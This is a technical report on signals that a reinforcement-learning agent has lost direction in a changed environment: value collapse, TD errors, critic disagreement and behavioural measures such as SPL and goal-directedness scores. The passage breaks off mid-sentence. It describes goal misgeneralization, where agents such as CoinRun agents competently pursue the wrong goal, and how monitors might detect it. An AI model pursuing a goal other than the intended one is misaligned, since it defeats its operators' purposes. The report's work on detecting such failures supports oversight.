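# Value Collapse and Critic Disagreement as Signals That a Reinforcement-Learning Agent Has Lost Direction

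## What it means for an agent to lose direction

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An agent that performs well where it trained can still fail in a new environment. It may competently pursue the wrong goal, or it may stop pursuing any goal and wander, loop or stand still until the trial ends. The term *loss of direction* refers to the second kind of failure, in which no plausible goal explains the agent's behaviour.

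An agent that has lost direction still outputs a probability for each action at every step and, in many designs, a prediction of future reward. If these outputs changed in a recognisable way when an agent loses direction, an operator could catch the failure early, but it is not obvious that they do.

### Policies, critics and the value estimate

An episode is one attempt at the task, for instance one level of a video game from start to finish. At each step the agent receives an observation (often an image), takes an action and collects a reward, which in many tasks is zero nearly all of the time. The *policy*, or actor, is the part of the agent that maps an observation to probabilities over actions. Training aims at a policy with a high discounted return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

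$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.999, a common setting, a reward of 10 is worth about 9.0 now if it is 100 steps ahead and about 3.7 if it is 1,000 steps ahead.

The *value estimate* is the agent's prediction of the discounted reward it will collect from the current state onward, and the *critic* is the network that produces it. The prediction is for the agent's current policy, which may collect far less than the reward available.

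Actor-critic methods train the two together. The one behind most of the experiments described below is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The agent first plays for a fixed number of steps with its current policy. For each step the algorithm then computes the temporal-difference (TD) error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

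where $V$ is the critic's output. Suppose the critic puts the present state at 8.0, no reward arrives, and it puts the next state at 5.0. The TD error is then about −3.0: the step went worse than the critic predicted. A weighted sum of this error and the ones after it gives the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the chosen action turned out than the policy's usual play. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, but it removes the incentive to move a probability beyond a band around its old value (20 per cent either way in the setting that scored best), so that a single batch of experience cannot wreck the policy. Meanwhile the critic adjusts its weights to shrink the squared gap between its predictions and the returns computed from play.

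After training, the agent needs only the policy to act, but an evaluator can keep running the critic and record a value estimate at every step with almost no extra computation. The critic learned its predictions from the policy's experience in the training environment, so its estimates anywhere else are extrapolations.

### Three outcomes in a changed environment

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it encounters later. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) lists some everyday causes: people who get in the way, materials that a robot's limbs cannot handle, and mechanical wear. A situation is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it differs from training in what the agent observes or in how the environment responds to its actions.

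Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that succeeded in training and then failed in two different ways when conditions changed. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that bot just as closely. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it kept collecting penalties even though its observations included the negative rewards. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

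An agent that follows the wrong bot shows *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new environment. An agent that gets stuck shows a *capability failure*, a failure to do anything sensible there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as low reward from an agent that continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward from the one it trained on. This definition rests on behaviour, so it does not require finding a goal inside the network. The formal version compares how well a goal-seeking model and an unoptimized one explain the agent's path. The paper does not formally define what counts as low reward, a gap that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) records. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task in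 the new setting. They classify the loss of that ability as a capability failure, however purposeful the agent looks.

This distinction affects which remedy will work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds and one of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

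In practice, the line between having a wrong goal and failing in capability can blur. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) objects that in real-world settings a wrong goal may often lead to capability failure. For instance, a hypothetical agent that learned to head for a certain corner of a maze might end up wandering in front of new walls that close that corner off, and its behaviour would then show little sign of the goal it had at the start.

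An agent can keep its direction in an unfamiliar environment. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, then placed them in mazes with pairs of objects that training had not prepared them for. A single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often for 89.7 per cent of the pairs not used to fit the scores, so the agents mostly had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young also counted episodes in which the agent reached neither object within 200 steps, which would include both lost agents and slow ones. Larger AI models may behave less consistently on long tasks. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that longer sequences of reasoning and action made errors less coherent, and concluded that failures on complex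 tasks will probably not fit the pursuit of any stable goal.

An alarm triggered by anything unfamiliar would flag many agents that can still pursue a goal competently, even if it is the wrong one.

### CoinRun

Several experiments in this field use CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) included a revised version in Procgen, a suite of 16 games whose levels are generated by an algorithm. The character must get past stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach the coin. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel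 image and chooses among 15 actions.

Generated levels matter because agents can memorise a small set of levels instead of learning skills that transfer. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfit strongly to small sets of levels in almost all of the games, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new ones. An agent that has only memorised its levels is likely to show capability failure on new ones, so studying goal misgeneralization requires an agent whose skills carry over.

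Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels. The coin is worth 10 and nothing else earns reward. In training, the coin is always next to a wall at the right end of the level, but in the test version it is at a random place that the character can reach. The actor and the critic share an image-processing network. The agent has no memory and receives one frame at a time, so the same image always produces the same action probabilities and the same value estimate, even if the character has been there before. In the test version, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Moving right had earned full reward throughout training and was apparently easier to learn than getting the coin.

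The possible outcomes in the test version look like this, if the original rules for ending a level apply:

| Outcome | What the agent does | Reward | How the episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Reaches the coin | 10 | At the coin |
| Goal misgeneralization | Passes the coin and runs to the right end | 0 | Usually at the time limit |
| Capability failure: quick death | Plays sensibly, then hits a saw or misses a jump | 0 | Early, by death |
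| Capability failure: loss of direction | Wanders, loops or stands still | 0 | At the time limit, or by a late death |

Langosco and colleagues count quick death and loss of direction together, as episodes in which the agent "dies or gets stuck", but here the two need to be separated. An agent that mistimes a jump was heading somewhere until the last moment, which explains its path up to then. Any warning sign would have only a few steps in which to appear, whereas a lost agent may go on for hundreds of steps.

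We also cannot tell from the time limit whether an agent has lost direction. An agent that has run past the coin to the far wall can go no further, but the level keeps running. The end of the episode can look just like standing still, and only the earlier part of the path shows that the agent was heading to the right all along.

Reward is a poor measure even of success. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked out, and it averaged about 5 out of 10 on ordinary CoinRun. Since only the coin gives reward, the policy must have reached it in roughly half of the levels without seeing anything. In the test version, an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it on the way, and Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible.

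### From low reward to a diagnosis

In the task with the coloured spheres, reward alone partly distinguishes the types of failure. Following the wrong bot led to heavily negative totals, whereas doing nothing or acting at random would usually score 0 or 1. CoinRun has no penalties, so an agent that sprints past the coin and one that paces in a corner both score zero, and an evaluator who sees only the score cannot tell them apart.

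To tell a misdirected agent from an incapable one, an evaluator can also score it on the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. One of their tasks is a maze in which a mouse must find cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal ("go to the corner") is also optimal for the true one. Such levels can never teach an agent to drop the substitute. The danger arises when an agent trains almost wholly on these levels and is then deployed where most levels separate the two goals. With standard training, agents in two of the three environments still pursued the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of training levels separated it from the right one, although 2 per cent had been enough to largely fix the problem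 in CoinRun. These agents also scored high on the substitute goal, so incapacity could not explain their low reward. The method is sound, but the evaluator must guess in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn.

Can an evaluator without such a guess find the answer in the agent's own networks? There are several candidate signals:

- The value estimate may fall when the agent stops making progress.
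- TD errors may grow, or stay negative for long stretches, when events depart from the critic's predictions.
- Several critics that trained separately for the same task may start to disagree (*ensemble disagreement*).
- A dedicated detector may score how unlike training the observations are, or the environment's responses.

The alternatives to value collapse and critic disagreement are measures of behaviour alone, such as how much ground the agent covers or how often it returns to the same spot. These measures require no access to the agent's networks.

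In this report, *value collapse* means a sharp or sustained fall in the value estimate within an episode, judged against the estimate's usual course in successful episodes. This comparison is necessary because the estimate also moves when an episode is going well. The term is descriptive rather than standard. It refers to the output of a trained critic whose weights no longer change, not to a network breaking down during training.

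Ensemble disagreement is meant to measure something more specific, *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of training experience and would go away with more. Uncertainty due to chance remains however long the agent trains. For example, a single CoinRun image does not show how fast the character is moving, so an agent that sees one image at a time cannot be sure where a jump will land. Critics with enough training should still agree on the average outcome. They may disagree about a kind of obstacle that never appeared in training, because they have learned nothing about it and nothing in particular makes their estimates match.

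Researchers commonly compare signals using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In an invented example, a detector scores each episode by how far the value estimate fell. Three lost episodes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four successful ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The lost episode scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. If the negative cases are instead two episodes of goal misgeneralization that score 0.8 and 0.5, the lost episode scores higher in three of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.5. The detector separates lost agents from successful ones very well but does no better than chance at separating them from agents with the wrong goal, so an AUROC means little unless the reader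 knows what the negative cases were.

AUROC also doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold. At a threshold of 0.35, the hypothetical detector catches all three lost episodes and wrongly flags one in four successful ones. At those rates, 1,000 episodes with 10 lost and 990 successful would produce 10 correct alarms and about 250 false ones.

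## Measuring aimless behaviour from the outside

A recording of the agent's position and action at each step of an episode is enough to measure how aimless the agent looks. The crudest measure is whether the episode ran out of time, but in CoinRun this also counts every agent that ran past the coin to the far wall. Counting revisits is more informative. An agent that paces between two platforms for 400 steps may cover only 30 distinct positions, so more than nine in ten of its steps lead to a place it has already been. A third measure is net progress per step, which is the straight-line distance between the start and end of a stretch of the path, divided by the number of steps in it.

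A sensible detour can look aimless on all three measures. A CoinRun character may have to step back before a jump or wait for an enemy to move away, and a mouse in a maze often has to walk away from the cheese to reach it.

Loops cause the opposite error. Suppose an agent circles a square block with sides ten steps long. After any ten steps it is at least seven steps from where it was, which looks like purposeful travel, but after 40 steps its net progress is zero. Measuring over a longer window detects the loop but raises the alarm later. Measuring how decisive the moves are misses a tighter loop, because an agent that circles the same four squares makes the same move from each square every time.

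### Path efficiency

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended a score that combines success with efficiency, *success weighted by path length* (SPL). For one episode it is

$$\text{SPL} = S \cdot \frac{L}{\max(P, L)},$$

where $S$ is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, $L$ is the length of the shortest path and $P$ is the length of the path the agent took. If the shortest path is 20 steps and the agent takes 50, it scores 20/50 = 0.4. Evaluators normally report the average over many episodes. The 2018 paper considered an average of 0.5 a good level in complex, unseen environments, so a score of 0.4 does not show that an agent was lost. SPL is still in use: *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) treats it as a key metric.

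Like reward in CoinRun, SPL gives every failed episode a score of zero, which limits its use for diagnosing failures. A simple fix is to drop $S$ and let $L$ be the shortest path to wherever the agent ended up. An agent that ran straight past the coin then scores close to 1, and one that paced in a corner scores close to 0. The survey's *oracle success rate* counts an episode as successful if the agent came close enough to the goal at any time. A large gap between this rate and the ordinary success rate suggests that agents reach the goal but do not stop there.

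SPL ignores time spent without moving. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that turning in place does not lower an agent's score, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes the same about pausing. An agent could stand still for 300 steps, then walk straight to the goal and score a perfect 1. *ObjectNav Revisited* also warns against comparing scores between tasks with very different path lengths, because a large deviation lowers the score only slightly on a long path but much more on a short one.

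A finer measure compares each action with the best one available. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it to a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moving through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. They stopped each attempt at 1.5 times the length of the shortest path to filter out cases where the agent was stuck moving back and forth. This cutoff also removes slow successes, since an agent that needs 50 steps to reach a goal 20 steps away would be stopped at step 30. The share of optimal actions fell steadily as the grids became larger and more cluttered. Since the task stayed the same, the fall probably reflects limited ability more than weaker pursuit of the goal.

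Wrong actions can also be directed towards a goal. In one set of grids, Arghal and colleagues included a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves led towards the key. Counting only errors would mean classifying these moves as aimless, although an attraction to keys explains most of them.

### Agents and devices

Whether a path looks aimless depends on which goals the evaluator considers. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built a test that makes this choice explicit. It compares two explanations of a path, one in which the system is an "agent" that picks good moves for some goal, and one in which it is a "device" that reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule. Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this test.

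Each explanation is a *mixture*, an average over many specific hypotheses. With $\tau$ for the path, $R$ for a possible goal and $d$ for a possible device,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the weight that each hypothesis gets in advance. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

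$$p(\text{agt} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

To compute the agent side in a grid with four moves, one first works out the best moves from every square for each candidate goal. The hypothetical agent takes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, so it also allows for clumsy agents. When exactly one move is best at each step, a path of $T$ steps with $T^+$ best moves has the likelihood

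$$p(\tau \mid R) = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{T-T^+} \cdot \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}.$$

If all ten moves in a path are the best available, the path's likelihood is 1/11. Long paths have tiny likelihoods, so it is easier to use the negative logarithm, where a lower number means a better explanation. The negative logarithm is 2.4 for this path and 13.4 for a path with only five best moves out of ten, which is hardly better than the 13.9 for guessing each move at random.

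The device model uses a table that maps the kind of square ahead and the last move to the next move. The first time a combination comes up, each of the four moves has probability 1/4. If the system keeps making the same move in that combination, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 1/2, and continues to increase, so repetition soon becomes easy to predict. When Orseau and colleagues made a system run in circles for 25 steps, the negative log-likelihood was 18.0 under the device model and 37.5 under the agent model. They got a similar result for a system that turned whenever it faced a wall.

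The test tolerates detours better than SPL does. One system took 66 steps to reach a target 36 steps away, which would be an SPL of 0.55, but the test still favoured the agent explanation over the device explanation (72.0 to 83.5, where lower is better). The test has more trouble with a change of goal halfway. When a system headed for one target and then turned to another, the test favoured the device explanation (64.5, against 92.1 for an agent) until Orseau and colleagues allowed the hypothetical agent to switch goals, which lowered the agent score to 30.3.

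Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four types of path in a 20-by-20 grid, without goal switching. Every accessible square was a possible goal.

| Type of path | How Langosco and colleagues built it | Agent (negative log-likelihood) | Device (negative log-likelihood) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success as in training | Shortest path from a random start to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
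| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual goal square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Robust success | Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 50 random moves, unless the path meets a memorised route and follows it to the usual goal | 72 | 69 | 0.067 |

The test separates the capability failure from the other three, including the misdirected agent that also misses its reward. But the device explanation fits only slightly better than the agent explanation, and its score is about the same as the 69.3 for guessing each of the 50 moves at random. Similarly, the random walk in Orseau and colleagues' own experiment scored 141.6 as a device and 144.1 as an agent over 100 steps, both slightly worse than the 138.6 for guessing, yet the test gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device. Both explanations failed, which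 is clear from the score per step but not from the probability alone. The score per step also distinguishes two kinds of lost agent, since it was about 0.7 for the system that ran in circles and 1.4 for the random walk.

These results are more a check on the definition than evidence about trained agents. Langosco and colleagues scripted all four types of path, so the correct label for each is known, but uniformly random movement is a rather convenient stand-in for a lost agent. A trained agent might instead walk into a corner and stay there. The test could easily classify that agent as goal-directed, because "Reach this corner" is one of the candidate goals. The definition also requires only that the agent explanation fit better on average over a policy's paths in the new environment. An evaluator who wants a label for each episode has to apply the test to each path separately, with less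 evidence for each label.

The bigger obstacle is scale. The test requires a list of possible goals with sensible weights and, for each goal, the probability that an agent with that goal would take the observed path. In a grid of 400 squares, an ordinary planning algorithm can solve for every goal. CoinRun has no such list and has too many states to solve one by one. Langosco and colleagues mention training a separate agent on each candidate reward and observing its paths, which they consider intractable in practice. Each of their own training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), so even 100 candidate goals would take about 3,000 GPU-hours, and researchers would still have to estimate the probabilities from sample paths.

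The device side also has a conceptual problem. A trained network is a rule that maps inputs to actions, so a broad enough class of devices contains every agent. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that if devices can be arbitrary programs, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of a program that can run any agent. The verdict is therefore informative only if the devices are simple.

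### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between two explanations with a score, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that the agent pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a goal $U$ and a policy $\pi$ that chooses among $|A|$ actions, it is

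$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \left( \log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|} \right).$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ models an agent that pursues $U$ with a level of competence set by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more reliably. Taking the maximum over $\beta$ selects the level of competence that best fits the observed behaviour, so a mediocre agent can still score above zero.

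In MacDermott and colleagues' simplest example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that goes towards it 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative and the mouse's behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

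MEG for a single known goal isn't enough to establish loss of direction. The version for unknown goals searches over a class of goals and keeps the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. They made the agent's actions increasingly random. With 10% of its actions random, the agent scored 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting goal. At 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at 70% they were 0.003 and 0.1. An evaluator who measured only MEG for the environment's reward would have found very little goal-directedness even in the most competent of these agents.

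A second experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well on an easier task, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36, since the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares. With a single goal square, this score was slightly below the score for the true reward. The method searches for the best-fitting goal and can miss it, so low scores are less conclusive than high ones.

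Allowing a wide class of goals creates a new problem with loops. Consider an agent that steps back and forth between two neighbouring squares in the middle of a room. A goal that rewards only those two squares predicts every move, so the formula should give this agent a very high score. The agents-and-devices test would probably classify the same agent as a device, because a simple reactive rule also predicts its moves and the only goals the test allows are single squares. The two measures can therefore disagree about one of the most common pictures of a lost agent because they allow different goals. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the general problem that, with an expressive enough class of goals, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions.

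MEG is also hard to compute. The evaluator must be able to run other policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect that the computation may become intractable in high-dimensional settings. The score may also change under distribution shift, even for nearly identical policies, if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. This is a problem for a study of agents in new environments.

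Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid without cheese. No path is better than any other, so a mouse that is searching for cheese looks the same as one that is wandering. MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, which Rajcic and Søgaard take to mean that all behaviours have become equally goal-directed, not that the mouse has no goal. They also ask how to tell a goal from a slightly more specific version of it, such as this piece of cheese rather than any cheese. This objection matters less here, because an operator who wants to know if an agent is lost doesn't need to identify its exact goal. The mouse example applies directly to an agent whose target is missing from the new environment. Its path may look the same as that of an agent that has lost direction, and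 only its internal state could show the difference.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. Full use scores 1 and random performance scores 0. In a task with toy blocks, a model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower but can still score 1 if it does its best. Unlike the path measures, this method separates inability from lack of direction. To apply it to CoinRun, an evaluator would need separate tests of skills such as clearing a gap, run in the new levels rather than the training ones.

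### Falling rewards

Where rewards arrive at every step, an evaluator can ignore the path and watch for a drop in reward. This is harder than it sounds, because rewards within an episode vary a lot from step to step and depend on one another. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test that takes this into account. The procedure starts with a set of reference episodes from the trained agent in its normal environment. From these one estimates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the reward varies at each step and how the steps vary together. The test then computes a weighted sum of the new rewards $X$,

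$$s = \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1} X,$$

and reports deterioration if $s$ falls below a threshold.

$\Sigma^{-1}$ gives noisy steps less weight. If an episode has two independent steps whose rewards have variances of 1 and 100, the weights are 1 and 0.01. When both rewards drop by one point, the weighted sum falls by about one standard deviation, while the plain sum falls by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Greenberg and Mannor prove that the weighted test is the most powerful possible if rewards are normally distributed and the drop is the same at every step. The test can also raise an alarm in the middle of an episode.

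The threshold is set by simulating entire monitoring periods, because repeated testing will eventually produce a false alarm by chance. Each simulation resamples whole episodes from the reference set, which preserves the dependence between steps. The threshold is the value at which 5 per cent of the simulated periods contain a false alarm.

Greenberg and Mannor tested the method on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pendulum, running with a two-legged "cheetah" and walking with a humanoid. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5 per cent in all three. When they increased the penalty for movement, their tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. In the pendulum task, a test on the plain average missed the change even when the penalty tripled. The weighted test did badly with a longer pendulum, where most rewards fell but the few with large weights rose slightly.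 Running it alongside standard tests largely solved this.

In CoinRun, however, only the coin earns reward, so the test has no drop in reward to detect within an episode. Over many episodes, the test could show that the agent collects fewer coins, but not why. The procedure works for any signal recorded over an episode, so one could apply it to the critic's value estimate, which changes at every step.

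Newer monitors are designed to detect problems before the reward falls. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) tracks the agent's interaction with its environment one transition at a time. In 168 trials with a disturbance, the median detection delay was 42 observation windows, compared with 184 for a reward-based monitor. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) looks for changes in the environment by comparing sequences of states and actions. If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, a visit to a new state under an unchanged policy suggests that the environment has changed. If either is random, the new state may be due to chance.

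*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers changes to the environment that leave exactly the same distribution of paths under the deployed policy. For example, someone may lock a door that the agent never uses. Passive observation cannot reveal such a change, so the evaluator has to intervene to detect it. The agent has not lost direction, but it may do so as soon as it needs the door, and a behavioural monitor could not give advance warning.

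### Rivals and labels

Behavioural measures are an alternative to signals from the agent's networks, since an operator could watch the agent's path and ignore the critic. They are also needed to evaluate those signals. An AUROC for value collapse can be computed only after episodes have been labelled as lost or not, and because loss of direction is a kind of behaviour, those labels have to be based on behaviour.

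The evaluation becomes circular if the same measure is used both to label episodes as lost and to detect them. Suppose a researcher labels an episode as lost when its net progress per step is below some cutoff, then compares value collapse with net progress as detectors. Net progress gets an AUROC of 1 by construction, so no internal signal can beat it. A poor label can also make a useless signal look good. Suppose 100 CoinRun episodes timed out, and the agent had run to the far wall in 70 of them and wandered in the other 30. If the label is "timed out", a signal that detects exactly the 30 wandering episodes misses 70 per cent of the positive cases, while a step counter finds all of them. And if the value estimate collapses because the agent is lost, but the agent then stumbles on the coin, the episode counts as a success and the correct alarm counts as false.

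Published labels need a close look because the behaviours they distinguish may have been measured in different environments. Langosco and colleagues measured their CoinRun category "dies or gets stuck" in the training environments, where the coin is typically at the end of the level, but measured goal misgeneralization in levels with randomly placed coins. A signal that appears to separate the two groups might only be responding to the coin's position.

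Scripted paths avoid the circularity because the researcher knows the label before measuring anything, but a script has no critic to examine. For trained agents, people can label recordings without seeing the value estimates. It also helps to base the label on the whole episode but give every detector, behavioural or internal, only the first part. If the label has to come from a formula, the comparison should use at least two formulas that allow for different goals, since an agent stepping back and forth between two squares may count as lost under one and purposeful under the other.

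## How the value estimate moves when an agent progresses, stalls or fails

When an evaluator cannot tell from an agent's path alone whether it has lost direction, the value estimate is the easiest internal signal to try. To interpret a fall in the estimate, the evaluator first needs to know how it moves when nothing is wrong.

### Progress, plateau and collapse

Consider a task whose only reward is 10, paid at the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent reliably walks to the goal, an accurate critic's estimate at $n$ steps from it is

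$$V = 10 \times 0.99^n,$$

which is about 5.5 at 60 steps, 6.7 at 40 and 8.2 at 20. The estimate therefore rises by about 1 per cent per step during the whole approach, even though no reward has arrived yet.

Suppose the agent gets within 40 steps of the goal and starts pacing back and forth. The estimate may level off near 6.7, or it may collapse towards zero. Zero is the correct prediction, since an agent that paces forever collects nothing. But if the agent always passed through this spot on its way to the goal during training, the critic learned to output 6.7 there. The estimate then falls only if the agent sometimes got stuck in similar situations during training, or if the critic happens to extrapolate that way. So whether the estimate levels off or collapses depends more on the critic's training than on how badly the agent is lost.

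An agent without memory, like the one in the CoinRun experiments, is especially prone to plateaus because its critic cannot detect that the character keeps returning to the same spot.

The estimate can also be low because the agent is in danger. Suppose a CoinRun character stands 20 steps from the coin, in front of a jump that kills it half the time. An accurate critic gives about 4.1 before the jump and about 8.2 after a safe landing. The low value is correct, and the agent may be heading for its goal as directly as it can. An alarm that goes off whenever the estimate is below 5 would flag every hard jump.

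We cannot tell from a value estimate alone whether an agent is far from its reward or at risk of failing. With a discount factor of 0.999, an estimate of 95 per cent of the full reward could mean certain success in about 51 steps, or a 95 per cent chance of immediate success and a 5 per cent chance of death. The estimate is the same in both cases because the critic outputs a single average over everything that might happen.

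A smooth rise in the value estimate is not always a good sign either. In CoinRun, the image shows only the character's surroundings, so the coin is out of view for much of a level and the critic cannot estimate from the image how many steps remain. Yet an agent trained on only 100 levels had a smoothly rising value estimate, probably because its network had memorised how long each level takes. That agent completed over 99.9 per cent of its training levels but only 62 to 64 per cent of new ones.

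In other tasks the normal course is downwards. In the video game Breakout, the player earns points by knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, so each brick leaves less reward to collect. Near the end of a good game the estimate should be low. An evaluator should therefore compare the estimate with the same stage of successful episodes. For tasks with one reward at the end, a simple measure is the fall from the highest estimate so far,

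$$D_t = \max_{k \le t} V(s_k) - V(s_t).$$

The value-collapse signal stays near zero during steady progress and grows when the value estimate collapses. It also stays near zero when the estimate plateaus, so it misses any lost agent whose critic still gives a high value.

### The temporal-difference error as a test

An evaluator who knows how fast the value estimate should have risen can spot a plateau, and the TD error provides that benchmark. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) derives the two relevant properties and uses them to improve training, but they also apply to a trained agent whose weights no longer change.

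If the critic is accurate for the agent's current policy, the expected TD error after an action equals the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. Advantages average zero over the actions the policy chooses, so an accurate critic's TD errors also average zero in every state. Suppose an agent starts 60 steps from the goal and reaches it in 80 per cent of episodes. Success is worth 5.5 from that distance, so the first estimate should be 0.8 × 5.5, or about 4.4. A success exceeds this estimate by 1.1 and a failure falls short by 4.4, so four successes offset one failure.

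The second concerns the sum. Write out two consecutive errors and discount the later one:

$$\delta_0 + \gamma \delta_1 = \big(r_0 + \gamma V(s_1) - V(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(r_1 + \gamma V(s_2) - V(s_1)\big).$$

The two terms in $V(s_1)$ cancel. The same happens to every intermediate value in a longer sum, which leaves

$$\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l \delta_{t+l} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l r_{t+l} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

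The discounted errors add up to the reward collected, plus the discounted final value, minus the first prediction. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the final value appears only if the recording stops before the episode does. At the end of a complete episode, no reward is left to collect, so the term is zero. This identity holds for any critic, but the errors average zero only if the critic is accurate.

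Now apply this to a loop. An agent circles without reward while its estimate stays at a constant $v$. Each step produces the error

$$\delta = 0 + \gamma v - v = -(1-\gamma)v.$$

At $v = 8$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this error is −0.08. One such error is too small to notice, but 50 of them add up to −4, or to −3.2 if later errors are discounted. To avoid these errors, the estimate must rise by about 1 per cent per step, which happens when the agent gets closer to the goal but not when it circles.

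Adding up the errors helps because ordinary fluctuations partly cancel while the shortfall from a stall does not. Suppose that in successful episodes the errors scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that a stall produces an error of −0.08 at each step. One such error is only about a quarter of a standard deviation below zero. An accurate critic's errors at different steps are uncorrelated, so their sum over 50 steps has a standard deviation of about 2.1. The stall's total of −4 is almost two of these standard deviations below zero, and after 100 steps the stall is easier still to detect.

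The timing of the errors is also informative. Suppose an agent that normally always succeeds starts 60 steps from the goal, with an estimate of 5.5. After 20 steps of normal progress, the estimate is 6.7. The episode could then continue in several ways:

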